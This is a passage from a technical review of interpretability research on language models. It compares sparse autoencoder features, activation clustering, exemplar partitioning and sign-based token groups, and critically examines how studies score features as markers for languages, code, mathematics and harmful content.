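An SAE's features come in no particular order, so related features are not necessarily numbered near each other. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of features that fire in the same stretches of text. They ran Gemma 2 2B on 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books, papers and code. For each block of 256 tokens, they recorded which of the roughly 16,000 features in a layer-12 SAE had an activation above 1.

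Their preferred measure of how far two features fire together is the phi coefficient. Let $a$ be the number of blocks in which both features fire, $b$ and $c$ the numbers in which only the first or only the second fires, and $d$ the number in which neither does. Then

$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Suppose two features each fire in 100 of 1,000 blocks. If they were unrelated, they would fire together in about 10 blocks, and phi would be 0. If they fire together in 60, phi is 0.56. A simpler measure, the share of blocks in which both features fire or neither does, would rise only from 0.82 to 0.92, because most features are inactive in most blocks.

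Li and colleagues then used spectral clustering to group features that had high phi coefficients with each other. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other mainly on English prose. With three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. Four other measures of co-occurrence also produced a code and mathematics group.

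Li and colleagues formed the groups without labels. To name them, they ran 10,000 documents through the model and checked which group had the largest share of its features active in each block. The Pile records each document's source, so they could see that one group was most active on code and mathematics.

They also tested whether features grouped only by co-occurrence point in similar directions in activation space. In one test, they regrouped the features by the similarity of their directions and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above what they got after shuffling the labels of the second grouping. In the other test, they trained a classifier to predict a feature's co-occurrence group from its direction. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that of classifiers trained on random directions.

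These tests show that features which fire together are not scattered at random. They show less about how strong the pattern is, because with 16,000 features the chance level hardly varies, and even modest agreement can be hundreds of standard deviations above it. Some agreement is also likely because an SAE feature's encoder template usually resembles its decoder direction, so two features with similar directions will tend to fire on the same activations and therefore in the same documents.

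The region is also too broad to be a marker. In the two-group version, it contains roughly half the dictionary, and neither version separates code from mathematics. It could still narrow a search for code features considerably.

### Clustering the activations of single tokens

A simpler way to build a catalogue than training an SAE is to group the activations themselves, one per token, and treat each group as an entry. Jeffrey Elman did this in 1990 with a small recurrent network trained to predict the next word in two- and three-word sentences. Hierarchical clustering of its activations separated nouns from verbs, then divided the nouns into animate and inanimate and the verbs by whether they take an object. In 2022, Dalvi and colleagues applied hierarchical clustering to BERT's activations for words in context and had people describe the resulting groups.

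In 2026, a researcher used k-means to cluster nearly 25 million layer-20 activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recorded on 50,000 documents from the Pile. The researcher first divided the activations into 64 clusters, then repeatedly split each cluster in two until there were 2,048. The researcher credited Elman but knew of no earlier clustering work on large language models.

Even the first 64 clusters included recognisable groups of adjectives, verbs, nouns, place names, biomedical terms and drug codes. The noun cluster later divided into objects, spaces, concepts and groups of people. Other splits made little sense, and the first division of the verb cluster put "is", "was" and "are" on both sides. At the finest level, one cluster contained mainly the token "org" in Java import statements, and separate clusters contained "in" after a verb, in medical text and at the start of a sentence.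 These categories mostly describe single words in their immediate context. The Java cluster is specific to code but would cover only a tiny part of it.

To test the clusters, the researcher showed a language-model judge two sets of 20 short excerpts. One set came from a single cluster, and the other had one excerpt from each of 20 clusters. The judge identified the real cluster in about 97% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. In the same test on a 65,536-feature SAE for the same layer, it identified the real feature in about 79% of trials.

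The comparison favours the clusters because their excerpts came from much larger pools, which is also how the researcher explains the gap between the two methods. With 64 clusters, each had about 161,000 excerpts, so the 20 closest to its centre were the top 0.01%. By the researcher's estimate, each SAE feature had only about 39, so its top 20 included about half of everything it fired on. Weak activations tend to be less specific, as Templeton and colleagues found in Claude. Using more clusters doesn't remove the problem, since each of 2,048 clusters would still have about 5,000 excerpts on average. A fairer test would use excerpts from the same percentile range for both methods.

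A trivial cluster can also score high on this test. If all 20 excerpts highlight the word "in", the judge can pick them out immediately, even if the cluster captures nothing else.

### Exemplar partitioning

K-means needs a fixed number of clusters and repeated passes over the data. Exemplar partitioning, the method Rumbelow developed, needs only one pass and no fixed number. It first subtracts an average from each activation, because activations in the residual stream share a large common component that makes them all look alike. It then scales each one to length 1 and works through them in order:

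1. The first activation becomes an exemplar, the fixed reference point for a new region.
2. Each later activation joins the region of its nearest exemplar if the distance is below a threshold. Otherwise, it becomes a new exemplar.
3. The process stops when a full batch, usually of 16,384 activations, produces no new exemplars.

The user sets the threshold as a percentile of the distances between sampled activations. At the first percentile, an activation joins a region only if it is closer to the exemplar than about 99% of sampled pairs are to each other. A lower percentile gives more regions, and smaller ones. At layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, Rumbelow got 226 regions at the eighth percentile and 18,674 at the 0.5th percentile.

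The result depends on the order of the text, since whichever activation arrives first becomes the exemplar. SAEs have a similar weakness, in that two trained on the same data from different random starting points learn partly different features. Rumbelow proposes a statistic that predicts which regions would survive a change of order:

$$D = \log_{10}\left(n\,c^2\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of activations in the region and $c$ is their coherence, the length of their average vector. Coherence is 1 if the activations all point the same way and falls towards 0 as they spread out. A region of 1,000 activations with a coherence of 0.5 has a $D$ of 2.4, and a region of five with a coherence of 0.95 has a $D$ of about 0.65.

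To test the statistic, Rumbelow built dictionaries from the same text in five orders and paired up their regions. Regions in the top fifth by $D$ had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.83 with their counterparts, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the bottom fifth. The rank correlation between $D$ and stability was about 0.68, but region size alone gave 0.62 to 0.65, so coherence adds only a little. An unstable region is a poor candidate for a marker, though stability doesn't guarantee that a region is meaningful.

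Rumbelow also built separate dictionaries for mathematics (school word problems), code (short Python tasks) and chat (conversations with an AI assistant). At each layer of Gemma 2 2B, all three dictionaries used the same threshold.

| Layer | Mathematics | Code | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 regions | 44 regions | 58 regions |
| 12 | 62 regions | 42 regions | 73 regions |
| 20 | 54 regions | 42 regions | 89 regions |

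Chat needs the most regions at every layer and code the fewest, but the code consisted of short Python exercises, which are a narrow sample. Each dictionary was also built from a single category of text, so the counts don't show whether one dictionary built from mixed text would separate code from mathematics.

### How well regions detect concepts

The main test of exemplar partitioning uses AxBench, whose 500 concepts include "references to debugging processes and tools" and "terms related to root in mathematical contexts". Rumbelow used labelled texts to choose a region for each concept, so only the dictionary was built without labels.

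The best average score, 0.937, lies between the 0.911 of SAE features chosen in the same way and the 0.946 of supervised probes. It took about 3.6 million tokens to build the dictionary, about 1,100 times fewer than for the SAE. But 0.937 is also the best of ten results, from five thresholds and two ways of representing a region:

| Percentile | Regions | Score with the region's average | Score with its exemplar |
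|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18,674 | 0.930 | 0.914 |
| 1 | 5,796 | 0.937 | 0.832 |
| 2 | 2,037 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 4 | 686 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 8 | 226 | 0.889 | 0.866 |

Five of the ten settings beat the SAE, but only one beats a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores the model's activations and learns from labelled texts which words go with a concept. That classifier scores 0.931, so much of the benchmark seems to be solvable just from which words appear in a text.

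The last row shows another weakness of the benchmark. With 226 regions for 500 concepts, many concepts have to share a region, yet the average score with region averages is still 0.889. AxBench tests whether a detector can tell texts with a concept from a sample of texts without it. A region can score well for two different concepts, even though it then can't be a specific marker for either.

Single regions appear to be much weaker detectors on another benchmark, SAEBench, than on AxBench. SAEBench's tasks include recognising natural and programming languages, professions and news topics. With a dictionary of 203 regions at layer 12, a classifier that could use only one region was right 64% of the time. Rumbelow points out that this nearly matches a classifier restricted to one coordinate of the raw activations, but that classifier's accuracy was also low, at 65%. A dictionary of 5,129 regions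 raised the single-region accuracy to only 66%.

Rumbelow also compared the regions with the features of a Gemma Scope SAE for the same layer, using the 100 highest-scoring tokens for each. In the largest dictionary, with 20,295 regions, about 11% of regions closely matched an SAE feature, and fewer than 7% of SAE features closely matched a region. This suggests that two label-free catalogues of the same layer can contain quite different entries, although differences in the top 100 tokens don't prove that either method misses a concept.

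A further experiment comes closer to discovery without labels. It used 21 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Rumbelow looked for regions that contained activations from the fine-tuned model but none from the original, then listed the vocabulary tokens most similar to each region. In 17 of the 21 models, at least one of these regions had the secret word among its top four tokens, but recognising the right region required knowing the word. A rule that considered only the two regions with the largest increase in activations succeeded for 13 models.

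### Why regions follow the dominant feature

Regions are probably weaker than SAE features at representing properties that always occur alongside something more prominent. Some numbers make the problem clearer in Rumbelow's example of French and English colour words. Suppose the activation for a colour word is the sum of a colour feature with a weight of 5 and a language feature with a weight of 2, and that all the features are at right angles. The cosine similarity between "rouge" and "red", which share a colour, is

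$$\frac{5^2}{5^2 + 2^2} = \frac{25}{29} \approx 0.86$$

The similarity between "rouge" and "bleu", which share a language, is 4/29 (about 0.14). A threshold of 0.5 would therefore group the French and English words for each colour together. A threshold of 0.9 would separate the languages, but it would also give every combination of colour and language its own region. No threshold could group all the French words without the English ones, because "rouge" is closer to "red" than to "bleu". With ten colours, "French" would be spread across ten regions. An SAE could in principle give French a single entry and combine it with any colour.

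Rumbelow found the same pattern in real activations from Gemma 2 2B, using 300 short prompts such as "40 (blue) red". With three regions, the partition matched the final colour perfectly (ARI 1). With seven, it matched the pairs of colours almost perfectly (ARI 0.99). Finer settings split the pairs, and the ARI fell to 0.46 with 29 regions. No setting isolated the colour in brackets. Choosing the setting with the highest ARI would also have required the labels.

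K-means has the same limitation, since it also groups activations by distance. The three clusters for "in" fit this explanation, because the activations are grouped mainly by word and the medical context only divides that group further. If word identity usually outweighs language, a catalogue of regions will contain many entries for particular French words and none for French in general.

The regions may still contain information about the language. On SAEBench, a classifier that could combine all 20,295 regions of the largest dictionary reached 90.5% of the accuracy of one that could use the full activations. But training that classifier requires labels, and the result is a weighted combination of regions rather than a single marker.

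### Groups of tokens with matching signs

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, go back to the individual coordinates of the residual stream and keep only their signs. When they replaced every coordinate of the final activation with its sign, +1 or −1, the models kept 56% to 94% of their top-five accuracy in predicting the next token. When they shuffled the signs among the coordinates, accuracy fell to zero.

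They pass each token in the vocabulary through the model by itself, after the usual start-of-sequence marker, so the search needs no running text. For each coordinate, they record a sign that shows whether the activation is above or below its average over the vocabulary. For Qwen 3.5 4B, this turns every token into a list of 2,560 signs. Two tokens are similar if many of their signs match.

The algorithm then starts a search from every token. For "France", the 60 most similar tokens include capitals, other countries and French words. The algorithm finds the coordinates on which at most 60% of these neighbours share the sign of "France", and clusters the neighbours by those coordinates alone, which separates the capitals from the countries. It keeps groups of at least eight tokens whose signs are more predictable than those of random groups of the same size. It then merges groups that overlap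 by at least 90%, measured as the number of shared tokens divided by the number of tokens in either group.

Nalagatla and colleagues ran the search on four models, once with activations from about three quarters of the way through the model and once with the embedding matrix, the table that holds each token's initial vector.

| Model | Tokens in the vocabulary | "Concepts" from embeddings | "Concepts" from activations |
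|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | about 32,000 | 37,327 | 81,006 |
| Qwen3 32B | about 152,000 | 140,500 | 286,123 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | about 248,000 | 400,164 | 682,323 |
| Gemma 3 4B | about 262,000 | 480,798 | 422,645 |

The totals are a poor measure of how many concepts a model has. A separate search starts from each token in the vocabulary, so a model with a larger vocabulary tends to produce more groups. All eight models produce between about 0.9 and 2.8 groups per token. Qwen3 32B produces fewer than half as many groups as the much smaller Qwen 3.5 4B.

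The rule for merging also inflates the count. A typical group has about 18 tokens. If two groups of 18 share 17 tokens, each has only one token the other lacks, but their overlap of 17/19, or 0.895, is too low for a merge, so they count as two concepts. Nalagatla and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold determines the total and don't claim to have counted all of a model's concepts.

They also report that the average overlap between concepts is 0.000 to three decimal places. This does not rule out duplicates, because almost any two of the 682,323 concepts will be unrelated. If every concept had 100 near-copies with an overlap of 0.89, the average over all pairs would still be only about 0.0001.

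The quality test has a similar problem. Nalagatla and colleagues split each concept's tokens in half, worked out the concept's characteristic signs from one half, and tested whether those signs could distinguish the other half from random tokens. The average AUC, the chance that a token from the concept scores higher than a random token, was between 0.986 and 1.000.

Both halves belong to the group because their signs are similar. If you chose 20 people who were all within a centimetre of 190 cm tall, you could use the heights of ten to pick out the other ten from a random crowd very well, but that wouldn't show that the 20 have anything else in common. The score confirms that the groups are tight, and the near-absence of groups in untrained models suggests that training produces them. The score doesn't show that a group has a meaning, or that its signs could be used to recognise a category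 in ordinary text.

Nalagatla and colleagues built a catalogue from Gemma 3 4B's output matrix, which converts activations into predictions, and merged its entries into 16,000 concepts. To compare the catalogue with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), they used labelled documents to choose the best entries for each class and trained a classifier on those entries. With one entry, average accuracy was 83.7%, compared with 89.1% for a single SAE feature. With 50, both averaged about 94.5%.

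With one or two entries, the gap was widest on language identification, where the SAE reached at least 99.9% accuracy with two features. Nalagatla and colleagues plausibly suggest that because their concepts detect kinds of token, information about a whole document is spread over many of them. A concept that groups French function words, for instance, would be inactive wherever those words don't appear.

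## Scoring features against language labels

A dictionary built without labels does not show which features mark a given language, such as French. To find them, researchers run text in known languages through the model and score every feature on how differently it responds to each language. The choice of score matters because a feature can look like an excellent marker on one score and fail on another.

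### Difference in mean activation

Deng and colleagues use the simplest score, the one that picked out their French features. If $\mu_s^L$ is the mean activation of feature $s$ on tokens in language $L$, and there are $K$ languages, the score is

$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{I \neq L} \mu_s^I$$

In most of the ten languages Deng and colleagues tested, one feature in a layer scored far above the rest, and in some languages a second feature also scored high. The pattern was similar at four depths, from the first layer to the last, in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. If it holds generally, a language detector might need only one or two features per layer. As a baseline, they plot a randomly chosen feature, which scores close to zero. This is a weak comparison because most features are inactive on most text.

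The choice of SAE may have contributed to the pattern. For each layer of the Gemma models, Deng and colleagues picked the SAE with the second-lowest number of active features per token. An SAE that activates so few features per token is less likely to activate several French features at once.

Because the score subtracts the average over all the other languages, a feature shared by two related languages can outrank one specific to a single language. Suppose a feature has a mean activation of 5 on Spanish, 5 on Portuguese and 0 on the other eight languages. Its score for Spanish is 5 − 5/9, or about 4.4. A feature with a mean of 4 on Spanish and 0 on every other language scores only 4, so the shared feature ranks higher for Spanish, and it gets the same 4.4 for Portuguese. This happened in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, where the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish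 features.

The score also favours features with large activations. A feature that averages 30 on French and 20 on everything else scores 10, and would rank above a feature that averages 4 on French and 0 on everything else. Checking the mean for each language separately would reveal both problems.

### Entropy of firing rates

Andrylie and colleagues ignore the strength of activations and look only at how often a feature fires. Their method, SAE-LAPE, adapts a score called language activation probability entropy, which Tang and colleagues proposed in 2024 for finding language-specific neurons. For each feature, let $p^k$ be the share of tokens in language $k$ on which it is active. Dividing by the total over all $l$ languages gives shares that add up to 1, and the score is the entropy of those shares:

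$$q^k = \frac{p^k}{\sum_{i=1}^{l} p^i}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_{k=1}^{l} q^k \ln q^k$$

A feature that fires in only one language has an entropy of 0. One that fires equally often in all 15 of the languages they studied has an entropy of ln 15, or 2.71. Low entropy therefore means high specificity, but it says nothing about coverage. Consider two invented features and three languages:

| Feature | French | German | Thai | Entropy |
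|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.37 |

Feature A fires on nine in ten French tokens and would make a good marker. Feature B fires on one in fifty and is nearly useless, yet it scores as slightly more specific because dividing by the total removes the difference in how often they fire.

Tang and colleagues dealt with this by requiring a minimum firing rate, set at the 95th percentile of all rates in the model, which was 0.505 for neurons in Llama 2 70B. SAE features fire so rarely that the same percentile is 0.0007, which would exclude almost nothing. Andrylie and colleagues instead require a feature to fire on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the texts in some language. The main dictionaries they used have 131,072 features per layer and allow 32 to be active on each token, so the average feature fires on about 0.02% of tokens,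 roughly 1/400 of the 10% threshold.

Each feature is also assigned to every language in which its firing rate is at least half of its highest rate across languages, and only features assigned to a single language count as language-specific. Andrylie and colleagues describe no entropy cutoff, so a feature with high entropy can still qualify. For example, feature 5889 in the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B counts as specific to English and fires on 18% of English tokens. Its entropy is 1.90, about the same as if it fired equally often in nearly seven languages.

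A rule based on frequency can also select features whose strongest activations are in another language. Feature 32154 in layer 8 was selected as a Japanese marker, but some of its highest activations are on fragments of Bulgarian words. A Turkish marker in layer 10 activates strongly on verb endings in Romance languages. Ranking by the difference in mean activation might order such features quite differently.

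### How many markers SAE-LAPE found

Andrylie and colleagues ran the search on all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, using 1,000 to 3,000 labelled texts per language. They found 540 language-specific features among about two million, or roughly one in 3,900, and another 503 shared by two or more languages.

The search found five features specific to Spanish, 13 to German, 26 to Russian and 33 to Japanese. This is roughly the reverse of what the dictionaries' training data would suggest, since that data was 74% English and the rest was German, Spanish, French and Italian. Each of these five languages had fewer specific features than any of the other ten.

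The likely reason is that a dictionary learns finer distinctions in text that is common in its training data. Andrylie and colleagues suggest this for English, whose features may be too narrow to fire on 10% of tokens. Spanish could have the same problem to a lesser degree. A dictionary trained on very little Japanese gains less in training from separating different kinds of Japanese text, so a feature that responds to Japanese at all may respond to most of it. If so, the number of markers for a language depends heavily on the dictionary and is a poor measure of how well the model represents that language. Repeating the search with a dictionary trained on equal amounts of all 15 languages would test this.

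### Using the markers to identify languages

Andrylie and colleagues identify the language of a text by counting how many times each language's features fire, over all tokens and layers, and choosing the language with the highest total. They tested this method on a dataset they hadn't used to select the features. With Llama 3.2 1B, the method performed slightly worse than fastText, a standard classifier that works directly on the text. The same procedure with language-specific neurons did poorly.

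The results for Gemma 2 were less consistent:

| Method | Accuracy, Gemma 2 2B | English texts identified | Accuracy, Gemma 2 9B | English texts identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 92.4% | 9.8% | 91.7% | 0% |
| Neurons | 89.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 9.6% |
| fastText | 98.3% | 100% | 98.3% | 100% |

With Gemma 2 9B, the SAE features identified none of the English texts and were slightly less accurate overall than neurons. On the other 14 languages, the SAE features identified an average of 98.2% of texts, compared with 98.1% for fastText.

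The detector mistook most of the English texts for Turkish. It recognised every Turkish text, but only 47% of the texts it classed as Turkish were in Turkish. Even if it classed every misclassified text in the other 13 languages as Turkish, it must have done the same with at least 86% of the English texts.

Adding up firings favours languages with many markers, and English has the fewest in both Gemma models. Suppose two English markers each fire on 80% of the tokens in an English text, while 40 Turkish markers each fire on 5%. In 100 tokens, the English markers fire 160 times and the Turkish ones 200 times, so the detector labels the text Turkish. Andrylie and colleagues give essentially this explanation, adding that the JumpReLU dictionaries used for Gemma do not limit the number of features active per token, whereas the TopK dictionaries used for Llama do. Dividing each language's total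 by its typical number of firings might remove much of the bias.

Even with Llama, the detector could misclassify mixed text. It classed a German sentence about a Russian chess player as Russian because the sentence gave her name in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and one Russian marker fired on both versions.

Deng and colleagues also treat English as an exception, leaving it out of their later experiments because, they say, it often behaves differently from other languages. Both studies used models trained largely on English, so English may be more of a default than a category with its own marker.

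The identification results are good evidence that the selected features track language on new text. They can't show that the features respond to anything beyond spelling, since fastText does at least as well with no access to the model. Deng and colleagues' experiments with mixed-language sentences test this more directly.

### FeatureFinder's statistical test

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando treat the search as a statistical test. FeatureFinder reduces each feature's activations on a prompt to a single number, then uses the Wilcoxon rank-sum test to compare the prompts in one group with all the others. The test looks at every pair made up of one prompt from the group and one from outside it, and counts how often the prompt from the group has the higher activation:

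$$U = \sum_{i \in g}\,\sum_{j \notin g} \left[\mathbf{1}(a_i > a_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(a_i = a_j)\right]$$

Suppose a feature's activations are 4, 2 and 0.5 on three French prompts and 1, 0.2 and 0 on three others. If each French prompt is paired with each of the others, the French prompt has the higher activation in eight of the nine pairs. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six prompts to call French, and two of them give a count of eight or more, so the probability of a count this high by chance is 0.10. The test uses only the order of the activations, so one very large value can't decide the result.

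FeatureFinder runs the test on thousands of features, and some will pass by chance. It therefore applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the features that pass. The procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

It then accepts the $k$ features with the smallest p-values. FeatureFinder sets $\alpha$ at 0.001. With 16,384 features, accepting 1,000 would require the thousandth-smallest p-value to be at most about 0.00006.

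This guards against differences that arise by chance, but a real difference can still be too small to matter. With 500 French prompts and 9,500 others, a feature for which the French prompt wins just 55% of the pairs would have an uncorrected p-value below 0.001. FeatureFinder therefore also requires a minimum effect size, measured by Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_g - \bar{a}_{\text{rest}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

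The numerator is the difference between the two mean activations, and $s_{\text{pooled}}$ is their combined standard deviation. FeatureFinder requires $d$ to be above 0.3, which is between a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5) on the paper's scale. FeatureFinder also requires the log-fold change, a measure of the ratio between the two means, to be above 0.5. The paper doesn't give the formula for this measure, but with natural logarithms the threshold would correspond to a ratio of about 1.65. FeatureFinder then ranks the remaining features by a composite score, for which the paper also gives no formula.

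These thresholds do little to ensure coverage. Suppose a feature fires on 10% of the 500 French prompts and 1% of the 9,500 others, always at the same strength. Its mean is ten times as high on French, its $d$ is 0.76, and its p-value is tiny. It clears all three thresholds while missing nine in ten French prompts. SAE-LAPE would reject this feature because the method requires a marker to fire in 98% of the texts in a language.

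### From 8,353 candidates to 69

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran the search at layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B on five groups of languages. They used a language model to screen the candidates for specificity and relevance.

| Group | Languages | Candidates | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germanic | English, German, Dutch | 753 | 30 | 4.0% |
| Romance | French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese | 2,453 | 18 | 0.7% |
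| Slavic | Russian, Polish, Czech | 571 | 8 | 1.4% |
| Semitic | Arabic, Hebrew | 3,394 | 6 | 0.2% |
| East Asian | Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 1,182 | 7 | 0.6% |
| Total | | 8,353 | 69 | 0.8% |

The 8,353 candidates amount to about one for every two of the dictionary's 16,384 features, though the same feature can be a candidate for more than one group. Most of these differences are probably real. At layer 0, Arabic and Hebrew prompts consist largely of tokens that never occur in the other languages, so it isn't surprising that thousands of features respond differently to them. But responding differently to Arabic isn't enough to make a feature a marker for it.

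The model judge therefore largely decides which features are chosen as markers, and the paper reports no check of its decisions against human ones. It could accept a feature because the strongest examples happen to be French, or reject a good marker because the strongest examples suggest something else. For example, one of Andrylie and colleagues' Korean markers fired on 997 Korean sentences in each of two datasets, but a language model that read its strongest examples described it as a feature for King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. A judge relying on that description might reject the marker as too narrow.

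As a further check, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the surviving markers' mean activation on each group's prompts and on random controls. The difference was significant for all five groups, with p-values below 0.0001. The paper doesn't mention a separate set of prompts for this check. If it reused the search prompts, the result was almost guaranteed, since the search had selected features for being more active on them. Because the comparison uses means, the coverage and specificity of the 69 markers remain unknown.

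### Whether FeatureFinder is unsupervised

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe the search as working "without supervision" but list the need for group labels as a limitation. Their descriptions of the test in the method section and an appendix differ on whether it compares labelled groups or clusters.

The program's operating instructions, which the paper reprints, leave little doubt that it scores features against language labels. The user supplies a separate file of prompts for each category, with names such as "prompts_french.txt", and the program returns a list of top markers for each category. The table of candidates is also consistent with this. Its rows are language families, and an algorithm working only from clusters could not determine that French and Portuguese belong in the same row.

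Like the searches by Deng and colleagues and by Andrylie and colleagues, FeatureFinder is therefore a supervised search through features that an SAE learned without supervision. It uses the category again when the model judge classifies a candidate as relevant or irrelevant.

The version in the appendix would be closer to label-free discovery. It would cluster the prompts, look for features that distinguish each cluster, and name them afterwards. But its markers could be only as good as its clusters, and even in the better of the two clustering experiments, the clusters only partly matched the languages. A cluster that mixed Spanish and Portuguese prompts would tend to yield features shared by both languages. The paper reports no language markers found this way.

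The phrase "without supervision" is accurate in the narrower sense that the user doesn't have to say which feature to look at, as they generally did with earlier tools for explaining features. This saves a lot of work, but it isn't evidence that an algorithm can discover the category "French" by itself.

### Why the studies find markers at different layers

| Search | Layers | What a marker needs | Where markers appear |
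|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | First to last | The highest difference in mean activation in its layer | At every depth shown |
| Andrylie and colleagues | All | Frequent firing in one language and at most half that rate in any other | Mostly middle to late layers |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | Layer 0 only | A significant difference of sufficient size, and the judge's approval | Layer 0 |

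Much of the apparent disagreement among these results comes from differences in method. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando looked for language markers only at layer 0, so the 69 they found there don't show whether later layers have more. Deng and colleagues ranked the features within each layer, which gives every layer a top feature even if that feature marks a language only weakly. Only Andrylie and colleagues applied a fixed standard to every layer and counted the features that passed.

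SAE-LAPE's standard probably favours later layers. Layer 0 activations depend heavily on individual tokens, so a feature there may be strongly associated with French and still fire on only a few French tokens. That is enough for FeatureFinder but not for SAE-LAPE. Features in later layers can respond to a whole sentence. When Andrylie and colleagues examined one English sentence, the English markers in the first three layers fired mainly on punctuation and words such as "has", "the" and "for", while two markers in the last layer fired on almost every token.

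The two papers also applied their SAEs to different activations. Deng and colleagues used the residual stream, so if layer 3 adds a signal for French, an SAE can still detect it at layer 20 unless something in between removes it. Andrylie and colleagues used the output of each layer's MLP, so their counts better indicate where MLPs write language-specific information, while a residual-stream search finds every layer where that information is available. The two sets of results could therefore differ and still both be correct for the same model.

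The dictionaries' training data may also affect how concentrated a language's markers are in the late layers. In Andrylie and colleagues' lists of features, the last four layers contain 27 of the 33 Japanese markers and 16 of the 26 Russian ones, but only four of the 18 Italian markers and one of the five Spanish ones. The training data included Italian and Spanish but not Japanese or Russian. French and German, which were also in the data, fall in between, with five of 11 and six of 13 markers in those layers. The numbers are small, and the languages differ in other ways, including their scripts.

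Andrylie and colleagues favour an explanation based on the model itself, in which early layers convert text into a form shared between languages, middle layers process it, and late layers convert it back into a particular language. Features common to at least nine languages are concentrated in the early and middle layers, which offers some support for this explanation. They also found that later features more often raise the probability of words in their own language. This is weaker evidence, because they measured the effect by multiplying each feature's direction directly by the matrix that produces the model's predictions. That calculation skips the layers in between, so it is less reliable for early features, whatever they represent.

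A direct comparison would apply one score and one set of thresholds to every layer of one model, using dictionaries trained on the same multilingual text for both the residual stream and the MLP outputs. None of the three studies does this, so the layer at which each finds language markers depends partly on its search method.

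## Markers for code, mathematics and harmful content

Language is a convenient category to test on. Most texts are in one language, people rarely disagree about which one, and many languages have letters or words that no other language uses. Code, mathematics and harmful content have less clear boundaries. A tutorial mixes Python with English, a physics paper is part prose and part algebra, and a question about explosives may come from a mining student. A model may have features for all three, but it is harder to say what they should fire on, and so to tell whether a search has found them.

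### FeatureFinder's 13 features

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also ran FeatureFinder's marker search on Python prompts, symbolic mathematics and harmful prompts, at three layers of Gemma 2 2B. These are the numbers of features that survived the screening:

| Category | Layer 0 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (symbolic notation) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Coding (Python prompts) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
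| Harmful content | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando think this pattern fits the expectation that early layers capture token cues and deeper layers capture more abstract properties. Thirteen features is a small sample, but the split is sharper than chance would usually produce. If category had no bearing on layer and the features were independent, the four harmful-content features would be this deep in only 4 of 715 possible arrangements, or 0.6%. The features are probably not independent, though, because one dictionary can contain several near-copies of a feature, and the features in each category came from the same prompts.

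Layer 11 is also less than halfway through a 26-layer model, so the table doesn't cover the second half. Li and colleagues' large group of code and mathematics features came from layer 12 of the same model, so the zeros at layer 11 are more likely due to the thresholds or the screening than to the model no longer representing code and mathematics.

As with languages, the only further check compared mean activations with those on random controls, so the features' coverage and specificity are unknown. Both would depend heavily on how the prompts define the category. Defining code by "Python prompts" leaves out other programming languages, markup, shell commands and English prose about programming. A feature that fires on "def" or on indentation could pass the test and still miss most code.

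"Symbolic notation" leaves out mathematics written in words. Rumbelow used exemplar partitioning to build a mathematics dictionary from school word problems, which are mostly ordinary sentences with numbers. A feature for "=" or "^" might do well on FeatureFinder's prompts but miss nearly all of these word problems. It would also fire on Python, so if the controls were ordinary prose, it could pass as a marker for both code and mathematics.

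One of the paper's case studies shows how a single feature can respond to both code and mathematics. The standard automatic description of feature 12773 at layer 4 was medical research terms, while FeatureFinder's was code snippets and equations. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tested each description on prompts that should and shouldn't activate the feature. The difference in activation was much larger for code and equations (a Cohen's $d$ of 13.1, against 1.0), but the two descriptions scored close together on the average of seven measures used to rank them. They classed the feature as responding to several unrelated things. Even if FeatureFinder's description is right, the feature would mark technical notation in general, which may be a more natural category for the model than either code or mathematics.

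### Why vague categories favour token cues

French text keeps repeating the same function words. Mathematical reasoning can take many forms with little vocabulary in common, and this may be a particular problem for sparse autoencoders. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyse a simplified activation with two parts:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

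The direction $v_1$ represents a cue that recurs in reasoning text, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$ represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, and is spread over $k - 1$ other directions. The sparse code minimises the reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the entries' absolute values. When the directions are orthogonal, the penalty shrinks every coordinate towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets any coordinate smaller than that to zero.

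Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and $g$ is spread over 100 directions, so that each of its coordinates is typically about 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue "wait" shrinks from 1 to 0.8 in the code and keeps 64% of its squared length. The other coordinates become zero unless they exceed 0.2 in magnitude. About 5% of them do, and those shrink as well, so the varying part, which carries the reasoning, keeps on average only about 1% of its squared length.

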